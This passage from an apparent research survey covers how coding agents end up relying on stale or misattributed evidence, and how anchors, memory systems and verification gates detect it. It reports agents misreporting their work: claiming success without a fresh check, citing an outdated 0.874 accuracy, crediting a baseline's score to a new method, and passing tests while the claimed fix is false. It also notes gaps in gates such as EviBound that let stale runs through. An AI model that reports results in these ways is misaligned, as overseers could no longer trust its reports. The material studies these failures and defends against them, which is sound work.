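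Finer anchors are most useful when each claim depends on a few values in a large shared file. They would help little with the 0.874, which depends on all the rows of train.csv that the program trained or tested on, so an anchor for each row would go stale about as often as an anchor for the file.

### Evidence, freshness and refusal

EA-Graph grades the strength of the evidence for a fact separately from its freshness. The evidence is "proven" if a program extracted the fact by a fixed rule or somebody observed it, "partial" if the grounds are incomplete, and "unknown" if nothing establishes the link. Anything a language model proposes starts as partial at best. A conclusion that rests on several facts gets the weakest fact's grade.

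Separating the strength of evidence from its freshness is useful for results like the 0.874. R1 finished normally and measured the score, so the evidence is strong, but it is stale for version B. A single confidence score would have to average the two, and an agent might report 0.874 for version B with "moderate confidence", although nobody has measured version B.

If any fact behind an answer is stale, EA-Graph withholds the answer and lists the anchors that changed, so the agent knows what to check again. Hsu and colleagues chose this design because they expect that an agent would use the answer even if it came with a caveat.

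A check of an old claim has three possible outcomes:

- **Unaffected:** nothing the claim depends on has changed.
- **Affected:** something has changed, and the agent can examine the new content.
- **Unprovable:** something has changed, and the new content is unavailable.

The vip price is unprovable. With only the first two outcomes available, an agent would have to guess. EA-Graph also separates this verdict from the decision about what to do with the code. The program can keep using 0.80, the last verified rate, while the agent reports that it can no longer confirm that rate. Otherwise an agent might delete working code just to show that it is unsure.

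### Testing whether the anchors are complete

A missing anchor causes the same problem as an undeclared input. If `price_for("vip")` also read a tax rate that had no anchor, the claim would survive a change in the rate. Hsu and colleagues give a condition that a program can use to test for missing anchors:

```
A claim's anchors are complete if
    everything the behaviour reads  ⊆  everything the anchors cover
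```

An anchor on a whole table covers all its entries. If which entry the code will read is known only at runtime, EA-Graph anchors the whole table, which is safe but causes more false alarms.

The two sides of the condition should come from separate sources. A program can extract from the source code what the behaviour reads, while the anchors come from a log of what the agent consulted when it verified the claim. Any item that the program finds but the log lacks is a missing anchor. Several agents in the experiment built this comparison without being told to, and one of them found a shared helper function that no earlier session had anchored. The comparison would still miss an input that both methods overlook.

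### Anchors against ordinary notes

Hsu and colleagues tested a reduced version of EA-Graph on seven software projects, or worlds, that a program had generated. In each world, the agent maintains a TypeScript translation of a Python reference that it can read but not run. The translation has 96 behaviours, all verified against the reference at the start. A new version of the reference then changes about eighteen values, swaps two steps in one behaviour and leaves out three definitions. The agent has one session, without feedback, to update the translation and label each behaviour as unaffected, affected or unprovable.

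The agent worked in each world under three conditions. In one, it had the anchored claims and a tool to recheck them. In another, it had prose notes with one line per behaviour, recording that the behaviour had been checked and where. In the third, it had no record. The anchored claims and the notes both covered all 96 behaviours correctly. Two Claude models, the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the more capable Sonnet 5, worked through every world in every condition, for a total of 42 sessions.

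The main measure was the F1 score for finding the behaviours that were affected or unprovable. F1 is 1 if the agent flags all of these behaviours and no others.

| Median F1 | Anchored claims | Prose notes | No record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 1.000 | 0.270 | 0.286 |
| Sonnet 5 | 1.000 | 0.971 | 1.000 |

With Haiku, anchors beat both alternatives in all seven worlds (p = 0.0156 for each comparison). This is the smallest p-value that seven pairs can give, since one of two equally good conditions would win all seven with probability 2 × (1/2)⁷. The researchers fixed the measure and the expected direction in advance but chose the exact test after the Haiku runs. Prose notes did no better than no record, though seven worlds are too few to show that the two are equally good.

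Sonnet scored 1.000 with anchors in every world. It also scored 1.000 with prose notes in three worlds and with no record in four, so the planned comparisons were not significant (p = 0.125 for prose notes and 0.250 for no record). The translation matched the previous reference, so Sonnet could recover the old values from the translation's data file. It followed the aliases in the new reference and compared the two sets of values. Haiku could have done the same but succeeded in only one of 14 sessions without anchors.

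Anchors therefore seem to save work that a strong model can do for itself, at least when a project is small enough to reconstruct in one session. These projects were unusually easy to reconstruct because their data were plain values that a program could read directly, but real projects may also have inputs that are harder to anchor.

The researchers also removed the version history. In an early round, 19 of 24 sessions had compared the new reference with the previous commit, and the three conditions performed about equally. An agent working in an ordinary Git repository can often make the same comparison. Anchors are more valuable for material that arrives without a version history, such as a supplier's software package, exported data or a saved web page.

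Whole-file checks can also cause many false alarms. In the experiment, an average of about 17 of the 96 behaviours in a world needed a flag, but a whole-file check would have flagged about 88, so roughly four in five of its warnings would have been false.

The wording of the question also mattered. In an early prompt, the researchers asked which behaviours were affected by a change in "something they depend on". Nearly every behaviour depends on a file in which something changed, so the agents marked nearly all of them as affected. When the researchers asked instead about the specific values and logic each behaviour uses, the median score with anchors rose from 0.67 to 1.000, with the same model and tools.

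### Correct warnings and wrong actions

In all 14 sessions with anchors, the agent consulted the store before editing. In 13 of them, it reported exactly the behaviours the store had flagged, for an F1 of 1.000. In the remaining session, Haiku received a correct list, but its own reasoning led it to reject most of it. It reported only 22% of the behaviours it should have, for an F1 of 0.364.

Another Haiku session classified every behaviour correctly, but while updating the translation it regenerated the whole data file and changed the order of an operation. The program passed 520 of 576 hidden checks before the edits and none afterwards. More generally, knowing what was stale did not make Haiku good at repairs. In the median anchored session, Haiku fixed 10% of the fixable failing checks, while Sonnet fixed 77% to 85% depending on the condition.

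Two Sonnet sessions without anchors trusted a different kind of stale evidence. Python saves compiled copies of source files, called bytecode, and the researchers had accidentally left some in the reference folder. This bytecode came from a version older than the one the translation had been verified against. The two agents compared it with the new reference, so they also flagged changes from an earlier update. They found every behaviour that needed a flag, but nearly half of their flags were wrong, and they scored 0.694 and 0.718. Two other agents found the same bytecode, decided that it belonged to an unrelated state, and scored 1.000 and 0.970.

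No agent invented a missing definition, although Haiku filled one in with an empty value in two sessions. Each model ran only once per world and condition, which is too few runs to estimate how often an agent would dismiss a correct warning. The study also covers only one model family, and the researchers lost the data they needed to compare costs.

### When old and new facts appear together

A tool can help by giving the agent the current information without removing the old, but several experiments show that the old information still causes errors.

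Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, collected 17 real changes to functions in five Python projects, most of which added or removed one argument. They asked two models to write code that calls each function and varied which version the models could see. They did not tell the models which version was current.

| Calls that matched the old version | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | GPT-4.1 mini |
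|---|---|---|
| Saw only the current version | 0 of 17 | 0 of 17 |
| Saw only the old version | 15 of 17 | 13 of 17 |
| Saw neither | 0 of 17 | 0 of 17 |
| Saw both | 4 of 17 | 5 of 17 |

When shown neither version, the models also failed nearly every time, but their calls matched neither one. The old code instead led them to a specific and plausible mistake, usually leaving out a new argument. The order of the two versions did not change the totals. Seventeen examples are too few for a precise rate, and both models are small by current standards.

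Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, told the models which fact was newer by numbering the four statements in each prompt and explaining that a higher number replaces a lower one. On 74 questions, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B both scored 100% when the prompt contained the newest fact and three unrelated ones. When the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with the obsolete version of the fact, Qwen2.5's score fell to 44.6% and Qwen3's to 87.8%. In all 50 new errors, the model chose the obsolete answer.

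Part of this effect may come from what the models learned in training. Many of the "new" facts were invented and the old ones were true, for example that Pierre Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*. A model has no such prior belief about version B's accuracy, so it may reject a stale score more easily.

### Adding dates and labels

In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested whether labels and dates help. They used four Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, which are far smaller than the models behind leading coding agents. In a typical scenario, an old note gives a meeting's location as Room A, while a calendar tool gives Room B. The tool's output was a line of fixed text in the prompt, so the models could not call the tool again or investigate, as a real agent could.

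The researchers presented the same conflict in three ways:

| Model | Both items, unmarked | Both items, with source and date | Old item removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 49% | 79% | 95% |
| 1.7B | 43% | 72% | 100% |
| 4B | 37% | 90% | 100% |
| 8B | 41% | 95% | 100% |

Source and date labels improved every model's accuracy, and removing the old item improved it further. The two smaller models still made mistakes in more than a fifth of cases when they had to rely on the labels. The removal column is a best case, because the researchers already knew which item was old.

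Wrong dates can also do harm. Without manipulation, the three larger models never followed the old note over the calendar, and the smallest did so 19% of the time. The researchers then made the old note look increasingly trustworthy, mainly by giving it a newer date than the calendar entry. At the strongest setting, the models followed it 63%, 72%, 93% and 100% of the time, from smallest to largest. A one-day difference produced most of the effect of a false date. The larger models read dates more accurately, which may be why false ones misled them more, though the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

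Copying results.json after the crash can accidentally give it such a false date, so a tool that labels results for an agent should show which version of the code produced each result rather than rely on the file's date.

Telling the models to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect and sometimes made them rely more on the old note. Marking the correct item as authoritative reduced reliance on the old note by 42 percentage points in the 4B model and 33 in the 8B model, but hardly helped the two smaller models. In a related test where the old note was the only information available, letting the smallest and largest models reason before answering did not help.

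### Recognising a stale fact and acting on it

An agent may know that a fact is out of date and still use it. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested this with 400 invented conversation histories in which a later remark makes an earlier one obsolete without saying so. For example, a user says that they cycle to work, and months later mentions a broken leg. The researchers asked three kinds of question about each history:

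- a direct question, such as whether the user still cycles to work
- a question with a false premise, such as a request for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day"
- an ordinary request, such as a commuting plan for this week

In half of the cases, the later remark concerned the same fact as the earlier one, such as two remarks about where the user lives. In the other half it had a knock-on effect, like the broken leg. The table gives the share of correct answers for each half, in that order:

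| Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini with CUPMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 92% / 69% | 30% / 10% | 91% / 89% |
| False premise | 30% / 14% | 0% / 0% | 78% / 75% |
| Ordinary request | 71% / 55% | 11% / 2% | 32% / 43% |
| Overall | 55.2% | 8.7% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the models without added memory software. It usually recognised an outdated fact when asked about it, but went along with most questions that took the fact for granted. Users of coding agents often ask such questions. For example, a user might ask, "Now that version B reaches 0.874, should we merge it?" when that score is outdated. An agent that would answer correctly if asked directly about the score may discuss only the merge.

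CUPMem is the researchers' own prototype. Whenever new information arrives, it searches for older memories that might be affected, including those on related topics, and decides whether each is still usable. When the agent later answers, it uses only memories that passed this check, and the system blocks premises that rest on outdated memories. With CUPMem, GPT-4o mini did better than Gemini overall, although Gemini remained better at ordinary requests.

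Deciding what is stale when new information arrives appears to be important. LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems that Chao and colleagues tested, retrieved the new information for 77.5% of the direct and false-premise questions. Even when it did, it answered 56% of the direct questions and 99% of the false-premise questions incorrectly. When it stored new information, it often had the old version in view, but judged that only 3.3% of those old entries needed an update.

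*When Does Memory Help?* (2026), which tests agents with long-term memory, reports a similar result. In its harder tasks, one system retrieved the correct latest value in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them.

### Following the consequences of a change

If the 0.874 is stale for version B, so is everything the agent concluded from it, such as a note that version B beats an older model. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, built a memory that follows these connections. It stores memories in a provenance graph and gives each one of four states. In the paper's example, an agent has chosen a hotel and then learns that it is sold out:

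| State | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Usable now | An unrelated note about the trip |
| Needs verification | Rests on something that changed | The claim that the hotel is a good option |
| Historical only | Useful mainly for questions about the past | The decision to book it |
| Superseded | Newer information has replaced it | The note that the hotel has rooms |

On 300 questions about 100 invented cases, answers with PACMI were 99% accurate, compared with 90% for the best alternative. Most of the gain came from a separate step that checks each question for an outdated premise. Without this step, errors on the 100 false-premise questions rose from 3 to 50. Turning off propagation to dependent memories raised total errors only from 3 to 11 (p = 0.057), so the study doesn't establish that propagation improves answers. Each case had only six old memories, and the model usually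 had the new information anyway.

The researchers also gave PACMI the connections between memories, so it did not have to discover them. This is less of a limitation for files and runs, because a build tool or tracer can record many of those connections automatically. Connections are harder to record for conclusions that an agent draws in prose.

One of the alternatives rewrote old memories in place when new information arrived. It answered only 42% of the questions about the past correctly, while PACMI answered all of them correctly. For the same reason, a memory should mark R1's score as belonging to version A instead of overwriting it.

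### Listing the candidates before choosing

Part of the difficulty is that a model answering from a collection of old and new facts has to find the relevant ones, work out which is newest and write the answer all at once. *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (Reddy and Challaram, 2026) splits this into two steps. GPT-4o mini first listed every fact that matched the question, with its version number. Then either the model or a short program chose the newest.

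With the same retrieved facts, answering in one step was 67.2% accurate. Listing the candidates first and letting the model choose was 76.0% accurate, and letting a program choose was 78.0% accurate. Most of the improvement came with the switch to listing candidates, but the prompt, output format and randomness setting changed at the same time, so the gain can't be attributed to the list alone.

The method works when the question is about the current value and every candidate has a version number. On 45 questions about more natural conversations, the two-step method got 26 right and the one-step method got 29, a difference that was not significant. Some of those questions were about an earlier state or a total over time, so the newest value was the wrong answer.

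For an agent's results, the list could be very short: "R1, version A, 0.874" and "R2, version B, crashed, no score". A program with a record of the runs can produce it without a language model. Choosing the newest score would still be a mistake for a claim about version B, because that score belongs to version A. The rule has to be "use the score for the version in the claim, if there is one".

### Clearing stale evidence from a coding agent's context

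Most of the experiments above used small or older models, and many concerned everyday facts. In *StateTape*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested newer coding agents, including Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. They first examined the context of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at 403 moments when it was about to edit a file. Of the tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads) in that context, 73% were unnecessary for the next edit. Most of those were also stale, so about 53% of the whole context was stale.

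StateTape updates the context after each edit. A program works out which functions the edit changed, including functions that now call different code, and finds every item in the context that concerns them. A small language model then chooses what to do with each item:

- keep it, if it is still correct
- replace it with the current code
- remove it and leave a short note naming what changed
- replace a test result with a request to run the test again

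The last option is the most relevant to false reports, because the agent no longer has an old "all tests passed" to quote.

StateTape solved more tasks than the unmodified agent and four other methods in all 18 combinations of six models and three benchmarks. The gains were modest, averaging between 2.7 and 4.9 percentage points across the models, depending on the benchmark. On a benchmark of 48 tasks, for example, Opus 4.8 solved 30 instead of 28.

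The researchers also tested simpler versions with Sonnet 5. The full system added an average of 4.9 points. The gain fell to 1.8 when a language model judged staleness from the text alone, and to 1.5 when the system tracked whole files instead of functions. This supports EA-Graph's choices to detect staleness from recorded changes and to track units smaller than files.

StateTape assumes that only the agent's own edits can make its evidence stale, so it would miss a colleague's correction to the shared lookup table or a new price on a web page.

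*MemTrace*, by Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), deals with evidence that has left the context. When a long task exceeds the context limit, MemTrace stores completed work with a record of the state of the code at the time. It brings an item back automatically only if the conditions it depended on still match the current code and nothing has replaced it. For a test result, both the test and its recorded dependencies must match. If MemTrace can't verify this, the agent has to read the file or run the test again.

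Of 9,226 stored items linked to files, 57% were linked to at least one file that later changed. That figure overstates how many items were stale, since a change elsewhere in a file may not affect the item. With a DeepSeek model, MemTrace raised the share of solved tasks on one benchmark from 35.4% to 56.6%. None of the simpler versions tested removed only the freshness check, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from that check.

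Both studies counted solved tasks. An agent with fewer stale results in its context probably makes fewer false claims about them in its final report, but neither study counted such claims.

### Labelling, removing or refusing

A tool that has detected a stale result can label it, remove it, or refuse to provide it and explain why.

| Method | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Label the result | The agent can still compare versions | The agent may ignore the label, and a wrong label can mislead it |
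| Remove the result | The agent can't cite what it can't see | The agent loses the history, and a false alarm costs it valid evidence |
| Refuse and explain | The agent learns what changed and what to rerun | The agent may dismiss the explanation |

The experiments favour removing stale results from the agent's view over labelling them, most clearly for small models. But an agent that finds nothing may not know why, and could search for the old file or guess. Refusing to show the stale result and explaining why avoids this, and the old result can stay in storage for questions about the past. No study has compared the three methods directly on a current coding agent.

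In the running example, a tool could intercept the agent's attempt to read results.json after the crash and return this instead of the score:

```
results.json is STALE for the current code.
  Written by:    R1, exit code 0
  R1 used:       preprocess.py 3f9a
  Current file:  preprocess.py b27c
  Latest run:    R2, exit code 1, no results written
  To continue:   fix the crash and run the current code again,
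                 or request "R1's result" for comparison
```

The tool needs only the minimum record of each run and a hash of the current file to produce this message. It should also replace the 0.874 in the agent's context that R1 printed earlier, as StateTape does with old test results. Otherwise the agent can cite the number without opening the file.

Such a tool has to compare files as they are on disk. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a check that withholds code from the agent if the working file no longer matches the search index. It warns that comparing commits alone can let stale evidence through, since an agent's latest edits are often uncommitted. It also describes an index that still looked authoritative after it had stopped matching its own contents, because nobody was maintaining the freshness policy.

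Frequent false alarms also give an agent good reason to start dismissing warnings. With whole-file checks in the EA-Graph worlds, four in five warnings would be wrong. Even with precise warnings, Haiku reasoned its way into rejecting a correct list, so important claims also need a check that the agent cannot overrule.

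## Checking the report against the record before accepting it

A gate is a check outside the agent that a claim must pass before anyone accepts it. It can be a short program that runs when the agent submits its report. It needs the report, the record of runs, and the current hashes of the files.

### From report to verdict

Suppose the agent in the running example writes: "I rewrote the data cleaning in preprocess.py. The latest run finished without errors, and accuracy is now 0.874." A gate could handle this in four steps:

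1. Split the report into claims that can be true or false separately. There are three here: preprocess.py has changed, the latest run finished, and the accuracy is 0.874.
2. Bind each claim to the version it describes and to the run that should support it. "Now" means the current files, so the accuracy claim is about version B. The agent cites results.json, whose hash leads to R1.
3. Test freshness by comparing the inputs that the run recorded with the same files in the version the claim describes.
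4. Accept the claim, qualify it or reject it.

The claim about preprocess.py passes, because the file's hash went from 3f9a to b27c. The claim that the latest run finished fails, because R2 returned exit code 1. For the accuracy, the gate makes these comparisons:

```
claim:     accuracy = 0.874, for version B
evidence:  results.json c405, written by R1

reported value and value in file        0.874 = 0.874   pass
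R1's exit code and the code for success     0 = 0       pass
train.csv in R1 and in version B         91de = 91de    pass
preprocess.py in R1 and in version B     3f9a = b27c    FAIL
```

The last line rejects the 0.874. A gate that made only the first three comparisons would accept it. Before rejecting the score, the gate should also check whether any other run produced it from version B's inputs, since one such run would be enough to support it. It finds none, because R2 wrote only error.log.

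The agent can resubmit a narrower statement, such as "R1 scored 0.874 on version A, and the run on version B crashed", which will pass. Qualifying a claim is also useful when the record has gaps. If R1 had used version B but nobody had saved the library versions, the gate could accept the score with a note that they are missing.

*Loop Engineering* (2026), which proposes a way to coordinate coding agents, gives a formal version of the acceptance rule. Each evidence record has six fields: claim, artifact, version, verifier, result and timestamp. An agent may close a task only if the following holds, where H(G) is the current version:

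```
for every required claim q there is a record e with
    e.claim = q   and   e.version = H(G)   and   e.result = pass
```

If H(G) covers every file in the project, this rule is stricter than comparing a run's inputs, and correcting the README would force the agent to repeat its tests.

To keep a gate's verdicts, several designs store each claim as a separate record. In *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026), the record can include which field of a file someone read, its value and the comparison they made. The claim, the evidence and the verdict remain separate items, so a later check can withdraw a claim without altering the history. *Executable Code Knowledge* (2026) stores a named reason with each stale result, such as "source changed since validation", which shows the agent what to redo. The claims ledger in *Geist in the Machine* (2026)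 also records which claims depend on others, and when one fails, it marks its dependents as blocked.

Splitting and binding are harder to automate than comparing hashes. In *ScientistOne* (2026), a system that carries out research and writes papers, the writing agent does the binding by tagging each claim with its evidence, such as a line in an experiment log. A verifier then looks for the claim's number within three lines of that place, and drops claims tagged "unsourced". But if the agent cited the line in which R1 printed 0.874, the numbers would match, so this check needs the version comparison as well.

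*AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) describes three ways a tool can wrongly report that a programmer has fixed a problem: no check ran, the check was too weak to detect the problem, or the evidence came from an earlier revision and nobody checked again. A reader can tell from the record whether a check ran and on which revision, but not whether it was strong enough.

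### EviBound's two gates

*Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) tested gates of this kind on agents that run machine-learning experiments. EviBound relies on MLflow, a widely used tool that gives each run an ID and stores its status, measurements and files.

The approval gate works before any code runs. The agent submits a contract that lists the run ID, the files the run will produce, the measurements with their allowed ranges, and the status that counts as success. Three other agents must approve the contract, and the gate rejects placeholders such as "TBD". After the run, the verification gate asks MLflow four questions:

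1. Does a run with this ID exist?
2. Is its status FINISHED?
3. Are all the files in the contract there?
4. If the contract requires certain measurements, did the run log them, and are they within range?

Chen compared three systems on eight tasks, including training an image model and generating data. All three used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

| System | Tasks verified | Reported hallucination rate |
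|---|---|---|
| Prompts that ask the agent to criticise its own work | 0 of 8 | 100% |
| Verification gate only | 5 or 6 of 8 | 25% |
| Both gates | 7 of 8 | 0% |

The paper reports five verified tasks for the middle system in its overall results but six in its task-by-task results. With both gates in place, the approval gate blocked the eighth task because its contract contained placeholder values.

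These percentages are weaker evidence than they appear. A task counted as a hallucination if the agent claimed success and the evidence wasn't in MLflow. The verification gate blocks claims on the same grounds, so a system with a working gate was almost bound to score zero. In the prompt-only system, logging to MLflow was optional, so an agent that did the work without logging it would also have counted as hallucinating.

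The 25% is also odd because the verification gate correctly blocked the claim in both cases. In one, the contract specified eight measurements and the run logged five. In the other, the contract had a placeholder for the run ID and the agent forgot to log its files. The approval gate would have caught the faulty contracts earlier and saved the computing time, but the comparison doesn't show that it keeps additional false claims out of reports.

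Chen argues that eight tasks, each run once, are enough because a run ID either exists or it doesn't, and compares the question to whether parachutes save skydivers. That argument is fair for looking up a single ID, but not for estimating how often accepted claims would be sound on other tasks. Even if 35% of accepted claims were unsound, seven in a row would be sound about one time in twenty.

The gate also doesn't test whether a run is current, because none of its four questions covers the code version or when the run took place. In the running example, the gate would reject the claim if the contract named R2, which never finished, but every answer would be yes if the contract named R1. The approval gate helps a little by requiring a real run ID in advance, which encourages the agent to create a new one for each task, but the published algorithm doesn't stop a contract from naming an old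 run.

The fourth question is whether the logged measurement falls within the contract's range, not whether it matches the number in the agent's report. In one of Chen's examples of a false report, the agent reports an accuracy of 94.3% when the logged value is 76.2%. If the contract allowed anything from 0 to 100%, the gate would pass that run. Adding the code's hash and the exact reported number to the contract would close both gaps.

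*FactReview* (2026), a system that reviews research papers partly by running their code, counts a completed run as evidence only if its output corresponds to the claim and to the setting in which the paper reports the result.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

Mismatches between claims and outputs are a common problem in papers that agents write. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani et al., 2026) examines submissions to *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to fifteen recent scientific papers. The benchmark's AI judge passed only 21 of the 135 submissions on research integrity. The researchers took 256 numbers from 18 submissions and looked for the source of each in the agents' own result files.

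| Label | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Traceable: the files give this value for the quantity described | 158 |
| Wrong source: the value belongs to something else | 47 |
| Not found in the files | 6 |
| Not a claim, such as a chosen setting | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were real values that the agent had mislabeled. The researchers estimated this share at 81% after correcting for how they drew the sample. In one paper, the agent credited its new method with a score of 0.9992 that belonged to the baseline. In others, it reported a standard deviation as an error, or a single run's result as an average over three. One "overhead multiplier" of 1.57 appeared in the files only as a time in seconds. The six numbers missing from the files were not necessarily invented, since an agent may have calculated a value without saving it or taken it from another paper.

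The study doesn't count how many of the 47 came from an earlier version of the code, so it measures misattribution in general rather than staleness. It covers only one benchmark, and both labellers were on the research team. They labelled 48 of the numbers separately and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.89).

Searching the agent's files for the reported value, the obvious automatic test, accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers, depending on the sample. The search fails because a misattributed number is, by definition, somewhere in the files. Large result files also contain so many numbers that a match is weak evidence. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues changed the last digits of reported numbers to make them wrong, 88% of the altered values still matched a number in the files.

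They therefore built a checker that also tests whether the match is in the right place. It takes the words around the number in the paper, or the row label, column header and caption if the number is in a table. It compares them with the words attached to each matching entry in the result files, such as its name and file path:

```
score = shared words / ( √(words in either) × √(words in the claim) )
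```

The score has to reach 0.12. Since a number can reach that by luck, the checker also scores ten decoys, which are copies of the claim with the last digit moved up or down by 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. It certifies the original number only if it scores higher than every decoy.

One paper reported that an entropy, a measure of disorder, rose to 0.8749 bits. That value matches two entries in the agent's files. The better match, "half_chain_entropy_bits", holds 0.87487, which rounds to the reported number, and scores 0.38. The decoy values range from 0.8739 to 0.8759, and none scores as high, so the checker certifies the claim. A human also labeled the claim "traceable".

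Another paper reported a result of 0.1000 for an encoder, the part of a model that compresses its input. This value matches 24 entries, so a plain search would accept it. But the best match is a setting in a training configuration and scores only 0.11, so the checker doesn't certify the number. A human labeled it "wrong source".

The two tests catch different errors. Adding the context score to the search raised the traceable share of accepted numbers from 77% to 92%. Adding the decoys did not raise that share further, but it cut the acceptance of deliberately wrong values from 18.9% to 1.3%, which would matter if an agent invented a number close to a real one.

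With both tests, the checker certified 85 of the labelled numbers, and 78 of those (92%) were traceable. The researchers had fixed its thresholds before labelling anything. However, it certified only about 23% of all the numerical claims.

The checker would also certify the stale 0.874. For example, it might compare the claim "Version B reaches an accuracy of 0.874" with an entry named "accuracy" in results.json. If the claim and the entry each have three meaningful words and share one, the score is 1 / (√5 × √3), or about 0.26. A file with a single number can't match any decoy. The checker tests whether the number measures the right quantity, so a gate still has to compare hashes to find out whether it measures the right version.

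### Comparing the checker with a language model

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the labelling guide, the text around each number and the three best-matching entries, which is what the human labellers saw first. The table covers 129 numbers that were not used to tune any of the methods. Of these, 94 were traceable.

| Method | Certified | Traceable among those certified | Share of the 94 found |
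|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the value | 127 | 94 (74%) | 100% |
| Checker | 57 | 51 (89%) | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 91 (89%) | 97% |
| Checker and Claude agree | 52 | 51 (98%) | 54% |

Claude found nearly all the traceable numbers, but across the whole labelled set it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7. This is partly because Claude accepts about twice as many numbers overall. In the table, the numbers Claude accepts are as likely to be traceable as those the checker accepts. The two methods worked best together, with only one of the 52 numbers that both accepted being wrong.

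An uncertified number is more likely to be right than wrong. Of the 126 numbers that the checker did not certify, 80 were traceable. The researchers examined 37 such misses. In 13, the checker had found the correct entry but the score fell just short, often because one sentence reported several results. In 6, the file held so many similar results that a decoy did equally well. In the other 18, the wrong entry scored highest. A gate that treated "not certified" as "false" would therefore reject more good numbers than bad ones. For an uncertified number, the gate should instead ask the agent to name the file and entry, or pass the number to a person.

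Checking is much easier when agents keep good records. The researchers ran the checker on 99 submissions, and it certified 76% and 63% of the numbers from two OpenAI agents but only 8% to 17% from the other seven agents. They recommend that agents insert values into a report directly from result files instead of retyping them, and expect this to remove most of the misattribution they saw. Inserting values this way wouldn't help after R2's crash, because a report filled in from results.json would still show 0.874. The values would have to come from the folder of a particular run.

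### Checks that ran before the last change

For most reports about code, a check counts only if it started after the last relevant change. A change is relevant if it affects something the check depends on. A check that was already running when the change was made doesn't count, even if it finished afterward.

Comparing hashes is more exact than the timing rule, which would reject an earlier test that became valid again when the agent undid an edit. But the timing rule is useful for reviewing old sessions, because most logs show the order of edits and commands even when nobody saved hashes.

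*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies such a rule in a study of what coding agents do when an obstacle, such as a read-only folder, blocks their work. Each agent ends its task by calling a tool and stating whether it has verified the result. The study counts a claim of success as supported only if a relevant test passed on the delivered version of the code, in the real project folder.

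Their main experiment contained 5,674 such statements. The audit found support for 37, contradicted 17, and left the other 5,620 unresolved. The researchers point out that the true share of contradicted statements could therefore be anywhere from 0.3% to 99.35%.

A more informative follow-up experiment tested one fairly small model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, on real bug reports. In one of two setups, the software running the agent reminded it of the evidence that it was stuck and helped it write a request for help. If the agent asked for help, a script removed the obstacle and the agent continued. Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, then reviewed 252 sessions for cases where the agent claimed success without running a relevant check after the last code change.

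| Sessions with an unsupported statement | Ordinary setup | With reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked tasks, before any obstacle was removed | 13 of 510 | 5 of 510 |
| Blocked tasks, whole session | 22 of 510 | 32 of 510 |
| Tasks with no obstacle | 14 of 149 | 13 of 149 |

The reminders seemed to help at first (p = 0.035), but over whole sessions the count rose, though not significantly (p = 0.156). One likely reason is that 217 sessions with reminders continued after the script had removed the obstacle, compared with 83 without, so more agents got far enough to claim success.

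The last row is the closest to everyday work. About 9% of those sessions ended with a statement that was not supported by any check of the final code. Some of these agents may not have run any relevant test, so the 9% does not measure how often agents relied on stale evidence. A single AI reviewer that could see the overall results made the judgements, and no person checked them independently.

A gate could do part of this audit automatically. If the test runner saves a hash of the code with each run, the gate can check with one lookup whether any test ran on the delivered version. Someone would still have to decide whether the test was relevant.

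### When a fresh pass doesn't support the claim

A test can pass on the right version of the code even when the claim it is meant to support is false. In *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, Gao (2026) collected such cases from 118 bug-repair attempts by two fairly small open models. Gao counted a repair as supported only if the latest result of each of two named checks was a pass on the final code, confirmed by hash, which rules out stale results.

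One bug was in Django, a popular framework for building websites. Programs often hold output back briefly, and "flushing" sends it immediately. Django wraps the output stream in an object, and calling flush on that object did not flush the stream underneath. The Qwen model changed the object so that every write triggered a flush, but left the flush command itself broken.

The project's test writes some text, flushes, writes again, and then checks whether the underlying stream was ever flushed. With Qwen's change it had been, because of the writes, so the test passed. Gao then cleared the record of earlier flushes before giving the flush command, and also tried an output object that can't flush at all:

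| Code | Project's test | Flush command on its own | Output that can't flush |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Qwen's repair | Passes | Fails | Crashes |
| Devstral's repair | Passes | Works | Works |
| Official repair | Passes | Works | Works |

Qwen's repair left the reported bug in place and added a new one. The common precaution of confirming that a test fails on the old code before trusting a pass on the new code would not have helped here, because the test failed on the original and passed on both the good and the bad repairs.

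In a second Django case, Qwen corrected the order in which a query sorted records, and all six final checks passed. But the edit also removed a line that sorted related records, so another kind of query returned them in the wrong order. Django's existing tests for that feature detected the fault, but they were not among the six. In a third case, the Devstral model repaired the part of Django that watches files for changes, and the repair passed its two named checks. But the repaired code still reported none of the changes when Gao simulated a file system that records times coarsely.

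These cases don't show how often this happens, because they come from a small set of tasks and Gao designed some of the extra tests after seeing the repairs. They do show that a gate can reasonably accept "the project's flush test passes on the final code" for Qwen's repair, but not "flushing now works", which is false. *Loop Engineering* lists other results that agents could easily confuse in the same way, including a passing local test, a successful build, an accepted request to deploy and a healthy running service. A gate can use a list of which kind of result each kind of claim requires, although a person has to write it.

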